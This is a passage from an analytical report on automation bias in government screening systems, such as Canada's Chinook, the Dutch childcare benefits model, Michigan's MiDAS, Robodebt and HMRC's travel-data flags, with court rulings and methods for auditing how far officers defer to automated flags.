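Mehrara found out more about Chinook than Ocran or Haghshenas did. Her lawyer cross-examined the officer, who testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. The relevant field in GCMS contained "N/A", which IRCC uses when a file has no risk indicators. Justice Battista therefore concluded that risk indicators had played no part in the decision. The officer's testimony alone would have been weak support for this conclusion, but the GCMS record was consistent with it.

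The court also received a 1,105-page affidavit from Will Tao, the immigration lawyer who later wrote a thesis on IRCC's systems. The affidavit described the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which scans incoming applications for patterns found in earlier ones that involved, for example, misrepresentation. An officer in a risk unit receives a summary, decides whether to investigate, and sends the results to the officer handling the application. Battista accepted that bias could become a concern if the tool produced poor indicators that ended up in Chinook. However, the applicants' own evidence described a barrier and an anti-bias process between the two systems.

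Battista considered the court record complete without the Chinook working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet, because none of them was relevant to the mistake in this case. He described working notes as evidence of an officer's thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when a judge assesses reasons. He thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine everything an officer thought along the way. This position is practical, but automation bias is a fault in the officer's thinking. A court that looks only at the final reasons will catch the bias only when it leads to a bad explanation.

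The applicants had not asked for an order to produce the Chinook material, because IRCC had already deleted it. Battista said they should have asked anyway. If relevant material turns out to be missing, a judge can take that into account when deciding whether IRCC has justified the refusal. He also warned that deleting everything daily "may not reflect best practice", especially where a file has risk indicators.

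An applicant with an indicator in her GCMS notes would therefore have a better argument than Mehrara did. Daly, writing after the ruling, knew of no Canadian case in which the reasons themselves suggested that software had improperly affected a decision. He concluded that judicial review is a poor way to find out how government uses technology, and that critics should put more effort into access-to-information requests and changing the law.

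### The demand for clear evidence

Later applicants have had little success with arguments about the tool itself. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* discusses *Espinosa Cotacachi*, in which a woman cited the speed of the decision and the similar reasons the officer gave for refusing her and her relatives as signs that software had decided the case. The judge answered that the family had submitted the same supporting documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 case, the court required "clear evidence" before it would treat the use of Chinook as a problem, and there was no evidence that the officer had used it.

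In January 2026, the court dismissed *Kamyab*, another challenge by an entrepreneur. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reports that the judge rejected claims of "mass refusal" and inadequate reasons. Afshin Yazdani had represented Haghshenas three years earlier.

Without some rule of this kind, anyone refused through Chinook could ask for a new decision, however good the officer's reasons were. But applicants have few ways to meet it. Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that they must prove how technology affected their case, often without access to the information they need. Similar wording across hundreds of unrelated files would be better evidence than similar wording in one family's files, but someone who challenges a single refusal normally sees only her own file.

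Canadian courts sometimes require more disclosure when more is at stake. *Evidence required to strip refugee of status* (Keung, 2024) reports on Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali, whom Canada had accepted as a Somali refugee. The border agency later tried to revoke his status, alleging that he was a Kenyan who had entered on a student visa. The case involved photo matching, and according to the Federal Court's summary of what appears to be the same case, the refugee tribunal had denied his requests to find out how the agency obtained and analysed the comparison photographs. Ali won the case. Courts give visa applicants fewer procedural rights because applicants have no right to enter Canada and can usually apply again.

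The rulings also cannot show how often flags mislead officers. Most people who are refused never go to court, and those who do may settle. Prehar says that the government settled many of the early challenges to Chinook. It may have settled the cases where its reasons were weakest, in which case the reported rulings would make officers' reasons look better than they generally are.

### What lawyers find in the notes

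Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, has said she almost never sees risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes. Tao told Balakrishnan that the notes he obtained for clients once ran to several pages but had become scarce. Cassandra Fultz, of the firm DF Immigration, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals whose only stated reason is that the purpose of travel is not consistent with a temporary stay. Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a file in which the refusal reasons and the processing of the application had the same timestamp, which made him doubt that anyone had reviewed the application properly.

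These people are experienced and have read far more refusals than most researchers. But their clients are mostly people who had trouble with IRCC, and none of them offers a systematic count. The timestamp is also ambiguous, because officers can prepare their reasons in the spreadsheet and copy them into GCMS afterwards. Two identical times may therefore show only when the text was entered, and not how long the officer spent reading.

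The missing indicators have at least two possible explanations. IRCC says that any indicator or keyword on a file appears in the GCMS notes. If that is right, lawyers rarely see indicators because few of their clients' files have any. Alternatively, officers may see indicators and fail to copy them into the notes. Comparing the spreadsheets with GCMS would settle the question, but IRCC deletes the spreadsheets and does not keep overall statistics on indicators and keywords.

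### Job duties that nobody had claimed

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked at McMaster University in Ontario. According to the refusal letter, her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The letter listed those duties as wiring control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting, none of which she had done or claimed to have done.

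The Toronto Star first reported the case in March. Adé's refusal letter ended with a disclaimer that IRCC had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified the generated content. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), this was apparently the first time the department had acknowledged such use in a refusal. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked for a reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file.

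Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) adds that IRCC said a human officer made the decision and generative AI played no role in it. This is hard to reconcile with the refusal letter, which based the refusal on the description of Adé's duties. If AI wrote that description, it contributed to the decision. IRCC had also told the minister that it does not allow generative AI tools to support decisions on applications.

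The officer's check clearly failed, because anyone who compared the duties with Adé's application should have seen the mismatch. The reason is less certain. The officer may have trusted the generated text, which would be a commission error caused by automation bias. Or she may have pasted in text from someone else's file, or approved the letter without reading it. Vukelic believes the AI invented the duties, and said he would love to see what the officer saw.

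If the officer had written only that Adé's duties did not match the claimed occupation, Adé would have known that the conclusion was wrong but not how anyone had reached it. She might have assumed that her employer's letter was unclear and spent months obtaining a better one. Because the officer listed the duties, her lawyer, and later any newspaper reader, could see the mistake immediately. Specific reasons therefore help people detect errors even if the officer does not know what caused them. However, the embarrassment of having such errors exposed could tempt a department to keep its letters vague.

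### American visas, where a citation may be enough

Applicants for US visas can receive much less explanation. A consular officer refused an immigrant visa to Luis Asencio-Cordero, a Salvadoran married to an American, Sandra Muñoz. The officer cited a provision that bars people who seek to enter the country to engage in unlawful activity, but did not say what the activity was. Almost three years later, during the couple's lawsuit, the government explained that it believed Asencio-Cordero belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denied.

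In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a citizen has no fundamental liberty interest in her spouse's admission to the country. Muñoz therefore had no constitutional right to a fuller explanation of the visa refusal. US courts do not normally review consular officers' visa decisions. For refusals on criminal or security grounds, Congress does not even require officers to tell the applicant which provision they applied.

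The case did not involve a screening system, but it shows how little an applicant would learn if one had given the officer wrong information. With only the citation, Asencio-Cordero could not have known that he needed to rebut a claim about gang membership, whether it came from an officer, an informant or a database. An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, says there is no public evidence that AI approves or refuses US visas by itself. It may flag, summarise or compare information before the officer sees the case. Applicants for visitor visas are often refused under section 214(b), which generally means only that the officer was not satisfied that they qualified. If the dressmaker had applied to visit New York and received that refusal, comparing it with her old passport would not have revealed a contradiction.

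### Three European rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union has paid more attention to the step between the automated result and the human decision. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned a law under which governments check air passengers' booking data against databases and fixed criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court required a person to review each match individually before the authorities act on it. Governments must give the reviewers clear and objective criteria and document the review, and the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result.

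The court had figures showing why this was necessary. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks were false matches. Reviewers therefore rejected many wrong flags, but the figure does not show how many they wrongly accepted. The frequent errors probably helped keep them alert.

Under the European approach, a court hearing a passenger's case must be able to examine the evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine it too, except where this would threaten state security. A judge could then at least learn that a flag existed and whether it was wrong. In *Mehrara*, by contrast, Battista did not need to see the Chinook material because he could decide the case from the reasons and the evidence.

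In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a loan partly because of a score from a German credit agency. EU law restricts decisions with serious effects that rely solely on automated processing. The agency could say that it had made no decision because it only supplied the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, perhaps neither company would have had to answer for the automated scoring.

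The European court focused on how much the human relied on the output, whereas the judge in *Haghshenas* asked who had made the decision. The European question is closer to the problem of automation bias, but harder to answer. The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly", and an agreement rate alone could not supply one. The ruling also concerned private lending, so judges would have to work out how it applies to an officer who reads a file as well as a flag.

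In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, though telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

With that kind of explanation from IRCC, the dressmaker would have known that the software would have treated her application as routine if it had found a recent Canadian visa. She could have replied that she had one under her previous name. She would have found the error without learning any of the other rules.

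The court also held that a company that wants to protect its methods as trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who then decides how much the person may see. A similar procedure could address some of IRCC's and the Home Office's concerns about fraud, because a judge could inspect a keyword or threshold without publishing it. But an explanation of how software produced a flag would not show what the officer did with the flag.

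### Citron's proposal

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed a more direct remedy in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She wanted agencies to require the officials who hear appeals to explain in detail any reliance on an automated system's output. She also wanted agencies to train these officials about automation bias and keep audit trails. Her main examples were American public benefits systems, but the requirement to explain could apply equally to an officer who makes the first decision on a visa.

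Requiring officers to disclose when a flag contributed to a refusal would bring the flag into the written reasons, which are what judges review. If an officer wrote that he had refused a dressmaker partly because the system found no earlier visa, she could point to the visa in her old passport, and a judge could hardly call the flag irrelevant. The officer might also look for the visa before writing that sentence. The rule would make it less convenient to follow a flag without checking it. By contrast, officers using the Home Office's IPIC tool must explain their decisions only when they reject its recommendations.

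The time required would depend on how much detail the agency wanted. One extra minute on each of 100,000 flagged refusals comes to about 1,670 hours, or roughly one officer's working year. Five minutes each would take five officers a year. This is not much for a large department, but managers would have to lower daily targets to match. Otherwise, officers would make up the time by reading less of the file.

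The proposal works only when officers know they are relying on a flag, so it would do little where an agency hides its flags from officers, as IRCC says it does for visitor visas. Officers may also learn to use a safe stock sentence, like the standard wording about routing in some UK visa files, and a notes generator could easily add one to every refusal.

Officers would find it harder to satisfy Citron's requirement with a stock phrase if they had to name the evidence for the flag and any evidence against it. An applicant could then check the answer for errors and omissions, much as Adé could check the list of her supposed duties. An officer who had never opened the old passport, for example, could not cite it, and the dressmaker would notice the omission.

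Canada already has part of the necessary framework. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making* explains that the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to notify people before using an automated system to make or assist a decision, to give clients a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached the decision, and to document such decisions. The directive is government policy and does not bind judges, but a department's failure to follow it could count against the reasonableness of a decision. However, a department could comply by describing the system accurately and giving sound grounds for refusal, without asking the officer how she interpreted the flag.

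## Inquiries after screening systems caused harm

A judge who reviews a refusal usually sees one file and the reasons in it, while regulators and public inquiries can demand thousands of files and question the officers who handled them. These investigations mostly happen after a system has hurt many people, and officers' deference to the system is usually only one of several causes of the harm they find.

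### What Dutch officers knew about the flag

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration, used a risk model to choose which new applications and changes an officer should check. According to a letter from the finance ministry to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), each month the model compared applications with earlier ones that officers had found correct or incorrect, and scored them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officers checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

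The officers knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report of the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), also concludes that they could not see which of the model's few dozen indicators had produced a high score. They could not defer to a score they never saw, but they could tell from the selection itself that a case had been flagged.

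Officers were also not told why the model had picked an application, which made it harder to check. Suppose it picked a mother's application because her child's nursery was 30 kilometres from her home. An officer who knew this could ask her about it and learn that the nursery was next to her workplace. Without the reason, the officer would have to go through the whole application and ask for anything that might be relevant. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities asked parents for more evidence without telling them what was wrong or missing. The officers could have named the missing documents, but they could not have explained why the model had picked the family.

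Canada's immigration department says it hides its visitor-visa triage from officers too, but the Dutch experience suggests that this safeguard has a drawback. In 2021 Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, tested a replacement system on 500 rent-allowance applications. Officers knew why they had received a file and told the applicant. This lets applicants respond to the suspicion, but officers can also defer to it.

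### Discrimination, harsh law and deference

The model discriminated before any officer opened a file, because one of its indicators raised the score of applicants without Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found no objective justification for this and, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful data processing.

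Such an indicator does harm even if officers judge every file perfectly. Suppose 5% of applications from both Dutch and non-Dutch parents contain an error. If the model sends officers 100 files from Dutch parents and 400 from non-Dutch parents, chosen at random within each group, the officers will find 5 errors among the Dutch parents and 20 among the non-Dutch parents. Four times as many non-Dutch families will have to repay money, although both groups made errors at the same rate.

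Some of the discrimination did not need a model at all. In separate investigations of organised fraud, staff searched for applicants by nationality themselves.

The law then made small mistakes very expensive. According to van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, it contained no hardship clause, and an unclear article contributed to an all-or-nothing approach. Under such an approach, for example, a mother who received €10,000 but could not account for €300 of her own contribution to the nursery's fees could have to repay all of it. The officer who noticed the missing €300 would have been right, so the ruinous result would not be evidence of automation bias. The finance ministry acknowledged that checks meant to prevent large repayments had often caused them.

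There is less evidence about whether officers deferred to the system, and it points both ways. Toeslagen wrongly reduced parents' allowances when they did not send documents or when it failed to record the documents properly. An officer who did this may have treated the system's selection of a claim as good grounds for suspicion, or may just have applied a rule that a claim without documents fails.

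Officers' decisions on the selected files also became training examples for the model. If the office lost a mother's papers and marked her application as incorrect, the model could learn to flag similar families. But the nationality indicator lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Officers must therefore have cleared many of these families, but some of the examples came from files selected at random, so it is unclear how often officers cleared the ones the model had flagged.

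These facts emerged slowly. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019, when investigators visited the tax administration's offices and took statements, the director of Toeslagen said that the earlier answer had been incorrect or incomplete. A parliamentary committee then examined what ministers had known. A year after the model went out of use, the committee's chair, van Dam (2020), said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and senior officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm.

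### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Government Technology reports that from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide fraud cases without human backup, including cases from as far back as 2007. Staff had some part in other fraud findings from the same period, so comparing the two groups seems to offer a test of what human review adds.

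The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the findings with the US Department of Labor and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The reviewed findings appear to be the fully automated cases. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

The state auditor had already put the error rate at 92%, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), because only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so this figure alone would be a poor estimate for everyone. The later review also included people who had not appealed, and it found almost the same rate.

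The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, which prevented them from appealing in time. As a result, many wrong findings could stand unchallenged.

Government Technology describes the error rate for the roughly 28,000 findings with some human involvement as "lower — though still significant". Staff may have caught some of the computer's mistakes and deferred to it on the rest, but comparing the error rates cannot establish either.

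The two groups of cases may have differed from the start. If the computer decided the cases where nobody answered its questions, and staff handled those where the claimant had replied, the staff had better evidence. The staff's role is also unclear. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) mentions only "some level of staff involvement", which could mean a full investigation or a minor clerical step.

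The agency also limited its review to cases that had ended in a finding of fraud, so the 28,000 cases would not include any in which an employee looked at a flag and dismissed it.

| | Staff catch most wrong flags | Staff catch none |
|---|---|---|
| Flags sent to staff | 1,000 | 300 |
| Wrong flags among them | 900 | 200 |
| Wrong flags that staff dismiss | 700 | 0 |
| Fraud findings that remain | 300 | 300 |
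| Wrong findings | 200 (67%) | 200 (67%) |

Later reviewers would find the same 67% error rate in both offices, although employees in one had stopped 700 false accusations and employees in the other had approved every flag. Reviewers could distinguish the offices only by counting the dismissed flags.

The Michigan figures show that an employee's involvement did not make a fraud finding reliable. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015. Two years later, it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

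### Robodebt had few officers to defer

Australia's Robodebt scheme provides little evidence about automation bias, although it is often listed alongside the Dutch scandal as an automation failure. The government used the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, many of which it calculated by income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, and the software calculates a debt she does not owe.

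A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Automation bias could not have occurred in cases where no officer judged the debt, because there was nobody to give the calculation too much weight.

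Putting an officer back in the process would have helped only if the officer had evidence besides the incorrect averaged figure that the software used. The woman's payslips, for example, would have shown which months her earnings came from.

The scheme continued even though people knew about the problem. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunals had also ruled against the method in many individual cases. When senior officials continue a scheme after such warnings, the problem is different from that of an officer overlooking a page in a file.

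### Child benefit and flight records

In a more recent British case, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, wanted to find child benefit claimants who had moved abroad, because it pays the benefit to families who live in the UK. It used Home Office travel data to flag people who seemed to have left and not returned. Staff did make each decision, but HMRC had removed the check most likely to contradict the flag. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the case.

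The Home Office had advised that its data could not establish residency on its own. In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff therefore checked each flagged person's payroll tax records for signs that they still worked in the UK. Staff cleared 527 of 4,183 people before HMRC contacted them or stopped their payments.

The experienced staff were not available in time for the larger rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, in each case as soon as it opened an enquiry. It told the auditors that it had not automated these decisions and that staff had made the suspensions manually.

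This was probably true, but it was a weak safeguard. A temporary worker had a flag, instructions to suspend payment, and little evidence that could have changed her mind, so even a very sceptical worker would have found it hard to tell which flags were wrong. The process as a whole gave the travel data more weight than it merited, so it fits the definition of automation bias better than any individual worker's conduct does.

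Many of the flags were wrong for simple reasons. The data included people who had booked a flight but never taken it, and people who had flown out and come back by ferry or train. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and returned by road from the Republic. HMRC's chief executive reported in September that 744 of the 826 people it had investigated in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible (Marks, 2026). His figures imply that about 60% of those investigated in the rest of the UK were eligible.

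HMRC reintroduced a simpler payroll check in late October, and it cleared 5,327 people who had already lost their payments. The original check might have spared most of them the suspension, but perhaps not all, because the simpler version was less strict.

The flags also changed between the pilot and the rollout. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the rollout went back five years. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a flag was about the same as before.

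### Counting the wrong flags

The error rate in the British case depended heavily on when it was calculated. The percentages below are based on Marks's monthly counts of closed cases.

| Cases closed by | Share confirmed ineligible |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 41% |
| July 27, 2026 | 39% |

By late July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the flagged claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible. The share of wrong flags had looked higher in November, at more than nine in ten, because people who could easily prove that they lived in the UK did so quickly, while HMRC took longer to confirm that others were ineligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports more than 17,000 wrongful suspensions.

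Even the July figures are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible but unable to manage a 14-page form. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have been abroad.

Marks says that almost half of the cases closed since HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 were ineligible, and presents this as an improvement on 39%. That figure covers only about 650 closed cases out of almost 4,100 new ones, and the first rollout is a good reason not to rely on such an early result. However, HMRC has restored the payroll check before enquiries begin and no longer suspends payments at the start. Both changes should reduce the harm from wrong flags.

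### What a disaster leaves unmeasured

Inquiries examine an unrepresentative set of systems, because when officers regularly notice and correct wrong flags, there is no scandal to prompt an inquiry. The cases in this section therefore show how badly a screening system can go wrong, but not how often officers defer to one.

The selection may even favour systems to which officials defer relatively little. MiDAS was wrong in 93% of the findings that Michigan first reviewed, and about 60% of the people HMRC flagged were eligible. Errors on this scale are hard to hide, and people tend to make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. An accurate visa tool that misleads officers in 1% of cases could do much harm over many years without producing enough complaints for an inquiry.

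Evidence is also lost when inquiries start late. Toeslagen began using its model in 2013, but the data protection authority found no documentation of how the office had trained it before March 2016. The authority also could not establish how often staff had run monthly searches on applicants' nationality, because the employee responsible said he had deleted the results to comply with privacy rules. One set survived in an employee's own files.

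The British audit came much more quickly, about eight months after the problems became obvious. But the auditors did not examine individual claims, so they could not see how workers had treated particular flags.

None of these investigations measured what officers would have decided about the same people without the flag. HMRC's late payroll check comes closest, because it identified 5,327 people whose flags another source contradicted. But it does not show how many of those people the temporary workers would still have suspended if they had seen the payroll record.

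## What an audit must record and test to detect automation bias

HMRC could have measured how strongly the travel flags influenced its temporary workers by hiding the flags from some of them, or by also showing some of them the payroll record, while keeping track of who saw what. To prepare any screening system for such an audit, the agency has to record what each officer saw and did, and have some officers decide comparable cases under different conditions.

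### The record of each case

Most agencies already store the final decision and some reasons. An auditor looking for automation bias needs rather more.

| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Flag, score and the facts behind them | To group files for comparison and check whether the software had its facts right |
| System version | To rerun the rules that applied that day, and to avoid mistaking a change in the rules for a change in officers |
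| Whether and when the officer saw the flag | To separate the influence of a visible mark from that of the queue |
| Queue, and a code for the officer | To allow for strict officers and short deadlines |
| Time spent and documents opened | To see whether the officer could have noticed evidence against the flag |
| Any provisional decision made before the flag appeared | To see whether the officer changed course afterwards |
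| Final decision | To calculate refusal rates with and without the flag |
| Specific reasons, whether or not the officer followed the flag | To check them against the file |
| Any later reversal, and the reason for it | To help find flags that were wrong |

The agency should keep this record for unflagged files too, so that an auditor can compare them with the flagged ones. It should also save the flag exactly as it appeared on the officer's screen, as Allegheny County did with its scores.

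AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, recommends recording both the action a system proposed and the one the person finally took. Both entries are essential, but alone they yield only an agreement rate. Adding the person's provisional decision makes the record far more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see an AI's recommendation, partly to leave a record for later analysis. Suppose an officer enters "approve" for the dressmaker, then sees that the software has marked the file as complex, and refuses her ten minutes later. The change does not prove bias, because the mark may have prompted the officer to read a page she had skipped. But an auditor would know which file to check for the evidence that changed the officer's mind.

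Review time is harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that they have become better at the job. A file may also stay open for forty minutes because the officer is at lunch. A log of the documents the officer opened is better evidence, because an officer who never opened the old passport cannot have weighed it against the flag.

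Reversals give an incomplete picture, because most refused applicants never challenge the decision. Some of those who do will win because they sent new documents, which does not mean the first officer was wrong.

### Hiding flags at random

The most direct way to measure the flag effect is to hide the flag on a random half of the flagged files and compare the refusal rates. The trials in Colorado and Utah worked this way.

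If officers normally see either "complex" or nothing, a file whose flag is hidden for a trial will look like an unflagged file. The trial would then compare a warning with an apparent all-clear and exaggerate the warning's effect. An agency can avoid this by showing "rating unavailable" on a random sample of all files, flagged or not. It can also use the unflagged files in the sample to test for omission errors, because officers may find more problems when they do not know that the system found none.

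Hiding the mark doesn't change the queue, so the agency has to vary the queue separately. Suppose it takes 8,000 files that its software marked complex and randomly divides them into four groups of 2,000. The refusal rates might look like this.

| | Ordinary queue | Complex queue |
|---|---|---|
| Mark hidden | 20% | 26% |
| Mark shown | 25% | 31% |

In this example, seeing the mark adds 5 percentage points to the refusal rate and being in the complex queue adds another 6. An agency that hid the mark but left every file in the complex queue would detect only the 5-point effect.

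An audit may underestimate the tool's influence if officers have learned what it flags, and it cannot identify mistaken refusals from refusal rates alone.

### Seeded cases with wrong flags

In a seeded case, the agency knows the right answer in advance. It invents an application like the dressmaker's, with the 2019 visa plainly visible in the old passport and a flag that wrongly reports no earlier travel. It then places the application among real ones and sees what officers decide. Some officers should receive the same file without the flag, because a few will refuse it anyway. If 24% refuse it with the flag and 9% without, the wrong flag raises the refusal rate by about 15 percentage points. The agency can test for omission errors in the same way, using a file that the system has wrongly passed.

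American airports have long used a similar test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has X-ray machines that project pictures of guns or explosives onto images of real bags, and screeners are supposed to spot them. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how TSA uses the results. Each airport's security director must check them every month and arrange more training for screeners who miss too many images. Headquarters can replace images that almost everyone spots, and re-examine those that people often miss in case they are unrealistic. Visa agencies would need to adjust their seeded cases too, because a case that every officer gets right is no use as a test.

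The airport images test only whether a screener misses a threat. A visa agency that copied the method would have to add wrong flags to test whether they sway its officers.

In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent TSA headquarters no results. TSA had switched the images off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and some older machines could not upload results automatically. TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported.

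In a separate programme, local staff recruited people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in the local tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. TSA suspected that local testers were having trouble keeping the tests secret. Staff at one small airport struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The gap later shrank, which TSA credited to better communication with the airports, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) still recommended that TSA improve the quality of its airports' results. Visa managers who write and mark their own seeded cases would have the same trouble keeping tests secret, and would also have an interest in a good score.

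Officers also learn to recognise tests. TSA says on its *Covert Testing* page that when officers begin to discover its methods consistently, testers start again with harder ones. A fictional visa applicant may be especially easy to recognise because she has no fingerprints, payment record or earlier correspondence. An agency could instead reuse real closed files with the names changed.

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to reveal overconfidence. In one of its examples, a benefits system proposes an amount of aid out of line with a family's income and needs. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could lead to a real one. This is a good reason not to put a false flag on a real person's file. It is a weaker objection to using an invented applicant, who cannot lose a visa, as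 long as someone removes the case before it enters the agency's statistics or trains the next version of the software. Officers who know they are in a test environment will probably look harder for mistakes than they would late in a working day with many files left.

Seeded cases are better for judging an office than an individual officer. If an officer gets 4 out of 20 wrong, her observed error rate is 20%, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

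### Blind review by a second officer

In a blind review, a second officer decides the same file without seeing the flag or the first decision. The agency can handle the original application as usual and reopen any refusal that looks wrong.

Suppose first officers refused 500 of 1,000 flagged applicants. Blind reviewers would have approved 110 of those 500, and would have refused 40 of the 500 whom the first officers approved. The flag can't be blamed for all 110 disagreements, because two careful people often disagree about a borderline file. The 40 disagreements in the other direction give some idea of how common that is. The reviewers would have refused 430 people in total, compared with the first officers' 500, which suggests that the flag raised the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points.

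Part of the 7-point difference may come from the reviewers. They may be more lenient because they know their answer will not let anyone into the country, and they may have more time. The agency can check this by also giving them unflagged files. If their refusal rate on those files is 3 points lower than the original rate, only about 4 of the 7 points can be attributed to the flag.

The files must also be mixed because reviewers who get only flagged files will soon realise it, as the Dutch benefits officers did. Someone must remove the first officer's notes and the name of the queue too, since either could reveal the flag.

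### Checking unflagged files

Random checks of files that the system passed are the main way to find omission errors in ordinary work. A reviewer examines each file in full, looking for problems that both the software and the officer missed. The reviewer should not know that the system passed the file. Canada's immigration department takes this precaution in its daily check of automatic approvals.

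Serious problems will be rare if the system works well, so the samples have to be large. If 1 in 100 passed files contains a serious problem, a check of 300 files will find three on average, but about 1 in 20 such checks will find none. An agency that reports no serious problems in 300 files has therefore not ruled out a rate of 1%.

These checks also do not show what caused an error. The officer might have missed the closed shop in the dressmaker's file even if the software had never approved her eligibility. To learn how much the approval contributed, the agency needs the comparison described earlier, in which some officers do not know that the software approved the file.

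### Comparing files near a threshold

If a system scores cases, an auditor can compare those just below and just above a threshold, as Albright did in Kentucky, using existing records instead of running an experiment. If a benefits agency flags claims that score 70 or more, and officers stop 12% of claims scoring 69 and 21% of those scoring 70, the flag probably accounts for most of the difference.

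The result holds only near the threshold, and a different queue or extra checks that start at the same score could explain part of it. If officers can see the score itself, they will be almost as suspicious of a claim at 69 as of one at 70, and the comparison will miss the score's influence. The method also does not work for keyword alerts, or for tools such as the Home Office's IPIC that select people by fixed conditions.

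### How many files a trial needs

Imagine that officers refuse 50% of flagged applicants when the flag is hidden and 55% when they see it. The usual formula for the number of files in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a trial of a flag with no effect would give a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 files with the flag shown and another 1,560 with it hidden.

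That is enough to measure the flag effect across all flagged files, but automation bias concerns the flags that are wrong. If a fifth of the flags are wrong and the 5-point rise happens only in those cases, the agency needs about 7,800 files per group to get 1,560 wrong flags in each. If nobody can identify the wrong flags, the agency can measure only the average effect across the whole group, which is 1 point, and detecting that would take about 39,000 files per group.

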